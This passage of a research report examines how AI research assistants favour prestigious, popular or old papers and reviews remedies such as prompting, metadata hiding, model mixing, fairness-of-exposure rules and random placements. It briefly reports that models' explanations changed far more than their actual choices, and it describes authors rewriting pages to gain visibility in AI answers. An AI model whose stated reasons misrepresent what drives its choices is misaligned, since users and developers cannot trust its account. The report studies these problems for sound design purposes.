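The small improvement from the mild prompt could be due to chance, and the prompt seemed to make all three frontier models worse. The share of changed choices rose from 21.2% to 26.0% in GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combined rise was statistically significant, but no single model's rise was. One possible reason for the rise is that the models relied more on venue, the cue with the most weight in the pilot, because the mild prompt did not mention it. The strong prompt reduced the share of changed choices in all eight models.

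The strong prompt may work better than it appears to in the table, because some choices would have changed anyway. The boost, which gave middling papers more impressive cues, provides a rough estimate of how many. The swap changed 22.4 more choices per 100 than the boost with the neutral prompt (44.2 against 21.8), and 10.4 more with the strong prompt (31.4 against 21.0). If most changes after the boost were random, the strong prompt removed over half of the swap's effect, but Jinadu and colleagues conclude that prompts barely help models resist inflated prestige. Repeating each prompt with unchanged cues would show which interpretation is right.

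Mentions of standing or newness in the models' explanations fell by three quarters from the neutral prompt to the strong one, but changed choices fell by less than a third. A developer who judged the remedy by the explanations would therefore overestimate its effect. The experiment did not measure whether the strong prompt led models to more or less relevant papers.

He tested a similar instruction against gender bias in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. It told the models to put relevance first and not to favour male authors or the more common gender. The instruction reduced bias modestly and inconsistently. When most of the listed works carried women's names, it strengthened the models' preference for the majority gender.

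### Hiding metadata

A tool can remove authors, venues, dates and citation counts from the text the model reads, then restore them when it displays the results. This is more reliable than instructing the model to ignore these details, because the model never sees them.

Hiding metadata still leaves the models' preference for some papers' content. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that titles and abstracts accounted for about 89% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences when the real authority cues were absent. The preference that models share leaned towards work on core methods, which is not necessarily a preference for fame. Hiding metadata might therefore remove much of the popularity bias and still leave many users with the same references.

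The size of the drawback depends on the question. A reader who asks about current treatment guidelines needs recent papers, and He notes that author information often matters when people select references. A tool could handle explicit requests, such as "since 2020", by filtering the list before the model sees it. This would not help when the date matters but the user has not mentioned it.

### Mixing models

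Assistants could also send different questions to different models. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, two lists of ten papers would have shared 0.83 papers on average if the models had chosen at random. When a single model made the lists, they shared about 0.50 more papers than that, averaged across models. Dividing the tasks evenly among eleven models reduced this excess to 0.36.

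Mixing averages out the preferences that differ between models but not those they share. If the differing parts were unrelated to one another, the excess with L models would be roughly

excess = shared part + individual part / L

Fitting this to the two results gives a shared part of about 0.34 and an individual part of about 0.15. Even with a thousand such models, more than two thirds of the original excess would remain.

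Uneven mixtures can do better. Alemohammad and colleagues searched for the best mixture on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, where the mixture kept 55% of the average model's excess (95% confidence interval 49% to 61%). But the best mixture over all the tasks used only the three least selective of the eleven models. The least selective model alone kept 60%, so most of the improvement came from choosing that model rather than from mixing.

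The least selective models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, were also among the lightest and oldest. They may spread citations more evenly partly because they are worse at telling which papers are useful. The experiment did not measure whether the papers they cited were less useful.

### Comparing papers of the same age

The simplest way to correct a citation bonus is to remove it. Designers who want to keep one can at least stop it from penalising new papers. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, compare each paper's citations with those of papers published at about the same time:

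R_i = (c_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here c_i is the number of citations paper i has, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of citations for the roughly 1,000 papers closest to it in publication date. Suppose a recent paper has 40 citations, and papers of its age average 10 with a standard deviation of 12. Its score is (40 − 10)/12 = 2.5. An older paper has 300 citations, and papers of its age average 120 with a standard deviation of 150, so its score is (300 − 120)/150 = 1.2. The older paper ranks first by raw citations, but the recent paper ranks first by rescaled score.

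Mariani and colleagues tested the method on 449,935 physics papers published from 1893 to 2009. They divided the papers into 40 age groups and counted how many from each group ranked in the top 1%. With raw citations, these counts varied about seven times as much between groups as chance would produce. After rescaling, the variation was about what chance would produce.

The researchers also checked where each ranking placed 87 papers that journal editors had named as milestones. A rescaled version of PageRank did best overall. PageRank gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited. The rescaled version did much better than ordinary PageRank soon after publication, but this advantage disappeared after 15 to 18 years. It also beat rescaled citation counts for papers of every age.

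Another method, CiteRank, favours newer papers directly, much as a recency bonus does. It matched or slightly beat rescaled PageRank on recent milestones but did much worse on old ones. Comparing papers within age groups therefore seems better than adding a recency bonus.

Rescaling corrects for a paper's age but not for its fame. An uncited paper in the recent group above would score −0.8, and a sleeping beauty would still rank low for decades. A brief burst of attention could also push a weak new paper to the top. Mariani and colleagues add that a wider collection might need a correction for field. They did not test the method with search queries, so its effect on the relevance of results is unknown.

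### Penalising similar results

Search engines can also avoid returning ten papers that say nearly the same thing. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced maximal marginal relevance for this purpose. The tool adds papers to the results one at a time, each time picking the paper with the highest value of

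λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, d_j)

Sim(d, q) is the similarity between candidate d and the query q. The second term is the candidate's similarity to d_j, the closest paper already in the results. The weight λ balances relevance against variety.

Suppose a tool has already picked one trial of afternoon naps. A second trial has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, while a study of shift workers has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3. With λ = 0.8, the second trial scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.50. With λ = 0.5, the study of shift workers scores higher, at 0.20 to 0.05. *Paper Circle* (2026) describes a paper-finding tool that sets λ to 0.8 in its "stable" mode and 0.5 in its "discovery" mode.

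The loss of relevance can be large. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) tested the method on 50 expert queries. The top ten results became about 24% more varied, but their relevance score, nDCG@10, fell by 20% to 25%. This score is higher when the most relevant papers are closest to the top. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also reports that the method consistently lowered this score in specialised collections. The drop in score may overstate the loss to readers, because nDCG gives full credit to a relevant paper even if it repeats the one above it.

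Selecting papers for varied content also does little to correct popularity bias directly, because ten famous papers on ten different aspects of sleep would fully satisfy the formula. The method helps lesser-known papers only when the famous ones resemble each other.

### Sharing exposure between groups

Designers can instead set a rule for exposure itself. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of item i as

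Exposure(i) = Σ_j P_ij × v_j

P_ij is the probability that the item appears in place j, and v_j is the share of users who look at that place. In their examples, they assume attention falls as 1/log(1 + j), so second place gets 63% as much attention as first, and sixth place gets 36%.

Their main example ranks six job applicants, but the same numbers can describe papers. Suppose three papers from famous laboratories have relevance scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and three from unknown ones have 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Ranking by relevance gives the second group about 45% less exposure, although its papers are only 4% less relevant on average. A tool can equalise the two groups' exposure by alternating between two orders. In the original example, this lowered the usefulness of the ranking from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%.

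The same rule can be expensive when relevance differs more. If the second group had relevance of only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would cost about a fifth of the ranking's usefulness. Singh and Joachims therefore also describe a rule that makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance:

Exposure(A) / Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) / Relevance(B)

A and B are the two groups, and the values are averages over their papers. A tool could define the groups by previous citations, for example. It could also assign each user one of the alternating orders, so that the same person gets the same results when repeating a search.

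Search researchers have tested exposure rules on scholarly queries. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that used 200 real Semantic Scholar queries, each repeated 100 times. The organisers measured how much exposure authors in richer and poorer countries received and compared it with a target based on relevance. They did not tell entrants in advance which groups they would compare. One team, which randomised its rankings, submitted the five best entries for reordering papers. Those entries were about half as far from the target as the median entry.

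Adding weights for authors' characteristics was less successful. In *University of Washington at TREC 2020 Fairness Ranking Track*, Feng, Saelid and colleagues (2020) combined relevance with author gender and location. According to the organisers' results, the team's plain keyword ranking came closer to the exposure target than any of its weighted versions. Biega and colleagues also found that reducing differences in exposure often reduced relevance, although the best entries kept relevance fairly high.

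These experiments concern lists, in which every paper has a place. In a written answer, papers the assistant does not cite may get no exposure, so an exposure rule would have to make the assistant cite different papers for different users.

### Reserving random places

A tool cannot learn that an unknown paper is useful if nobody ever sees it. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed giving unvisited web pages a small chance of appearing high in search results. The search engine fills each place in the list with a random unvisited page with probability r, and otherwise with the next page from the usual ranking. Based on simulations, Pandey and colleagues recommended r = 0.1, starting from first or second place, which would make about one result in ten an unvisited page.

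They tried a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. The site placed new items just below 20th place for some users and ranked everything by popularity for others. The share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% higher in the first group. The new items that turned out to be funny more than made up for the popular ones they displaced.

Early users get fewer useful results when an assistant includes new, untested papers. Suppose 60% of its usual results are useful, but only 20% of untested ones are. Reserving one place in a list of ten for an untested paper would reduce the expected number of useful results from 6.0 to 5.6. Later users benefit if the assistant can then identify which new papers are good.

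That benefit may be smaller for scientific papers than for jokes. In the Consensus search that Tay recorded, 523 papers passed the relevance filter but ranked too low for the final 50. If the tool filled five of those 50 places at random from the 523, each paper would appear about once in every 105 searches on that question. Few research questions are searched that often, and readers need longer to judge a paper than a joke. In the simulations, random places helped most when pages had a moderate number of visits and became unnecessary when every page had many.

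The reserved places would also have to be in the list the user sees. If the tool adds random papers only to the candidates given to the model that writes the answer, the model may pass over them, as models did with some papers in the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues. No one has tested whether showing models their less favoured papers more often would help.

### Opening the index

Access can matter more than ranking if the tool cannot read most of a literature. Agreements with publishers could give all users of an assistant the kind of access that a library login gave the agents tested by Al Kalbani and colleagues. These agreements would cost money, and each would cover only one publisher's papers.

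A partial agreement could create a new bias. If only large publishers signed, the index would hold the full text of their papers but only the abstracts of papers from small society journals. Asta's search already favours papers with full text. Designers could limit the number of passages per paper or reserve more places for abstracts, though the writing model would then have less detailed evidence to cite.

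Giving search tools better access to papers also would not change what a model learned in training. A chatbot that answers without searching would still favour open-access papers, as the models Naser audited did.

Adding books, forum posts and company reports to the index would help in fields such as AI alignment. It would also bring in more unreviewed material, so the tool would need a way to judge quality without relying on peer review.

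### Showing what the tool left out

Ai2 publishes how many queries led Asta to cite each paper. These counts would be more informative alongside the number of times the search retrieved each paper. Suppose an assistant cited two papers 20 times each, but its search retrieved one 1,000 times and the other 20 times. The retrieval counts would show that the assistant cited the first paper only 2% of the times it was retrieved, and the second every time.

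Individual users could also see the candidate papers from their own searches. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that finds up to five papers matching a research idea. The tool saves the queries, the candidates, their scores, the reasons for dropping papers and the final ranking. When it misses a paper, the user can tell whether the search never found it or a later step removed it. The tool also does not use citation counts to break ties when it selects the shortlist.

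In a test with 30 descriptions of known papers, Idea2Prior found 16, compared with 13 for ChatGPT's deep research function and 11 for Gemini's. ChatGPT's total includes one paper that the researchers credited by convention. The comparison is not well controlled, because repeating failed searches raised Idea2Prior's score on the ten easiest descriptions from five to nine. Idea2Prior's searches took almost nine minutes on average, compared with about five for the other two. The test is some evidence that a tool can keep a full record and still find papers well, but not that the record reduces bias or that users read it.

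Such a record should include what the tool did, not just a model's explanation. In the prestige experiment, the models' explanations changed far more than their choices.

An assistant could also search the papers that cite a given work for critical sentences and show them beside its own citation of that work. This could counter a bias towards support in how models cite papers. Liu and colleagues found that models turned between 12.5% and 31.1% of critical or contrasting citations into supportive ones, but turned only 3.6% to 7.6% of supportive citations into critical or contrasting ones.

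The model that writes the answer should not label its own citations. GPT-5.1 labeled 67% of its citations as supporting, while a separate model labeled 41% of them that way. The separate model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, so users would need to see the sentences themselves.

Balancing the results requires an explicit rule about the number of documents on each side. Penalising similar results would not be enough because, as *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out, documents on the same side can use different arguments and wording. But such a rule can also mislead. If 19 good trials support a treatment and one counts against it, showing one of each would make the evidence look evenly divided.

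### Who decides, who games it and who is harmed

All of these remedies require someone to decide which papers deserve more exposure. Singh and Joachims argue that no single definition of fairness suits every ranking. Job applicants have a strong claim to be seen, while a library book has little when the reader wants a different one. Scientific authors fall in between, because exposure affects their careers but the reader came for an answer. The competition's organisers grouped authors by the wealth of their countries, and grouping them by career stage or institution could have favoured different papers.

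Keeping the present ranking is also a decision about who gets exposure, because it includes a citation bonus. Tools could let users choose, as *Paper Circle* does with its two modes. But few of Asta's users specified dates or citation levels in their queries, so the default would probably still matter most.

Authors could also exploit the remedies. In the age-rescaling example, one more citation raises the recent paper's score by 1/12 (0.083) but the older paper's by only 1/150 (0.007), so a small group could raise their scores quickly by citing one another's new papers. If some places are filled at random, an author who splits one study into five papers gets five chances at them. Hiding metadata would make inflated credentials useless, but it would give authors more reason to write abstracts that models tend to pick.

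The evidence on how well such tactics work is mixed. Jinadu and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In the first, by Aggarwal and colleagues, rewriting web pages increased their visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. In the later one, by Puerto and colleagues, similar methods were largely ineffective, and any gains shrank as more people used them. Designers could make gaming harder by discounting self-citations and limiting how many random places one group of authors can fill.

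Promoting unknown papers will sometimes promote bad ones. Pandey and colleagues warn that many new web pages are of low quality and that too much randomness would cancel the benefits. In medicine, a flawed drug trial could mislead a doctor. To reduce these risks, a tool could exclude retracted papers, promote only papers that pass its relevance filter, and clearly label those chosen at random. For medical questions, it could also list them separately instead of including them in the written answer.
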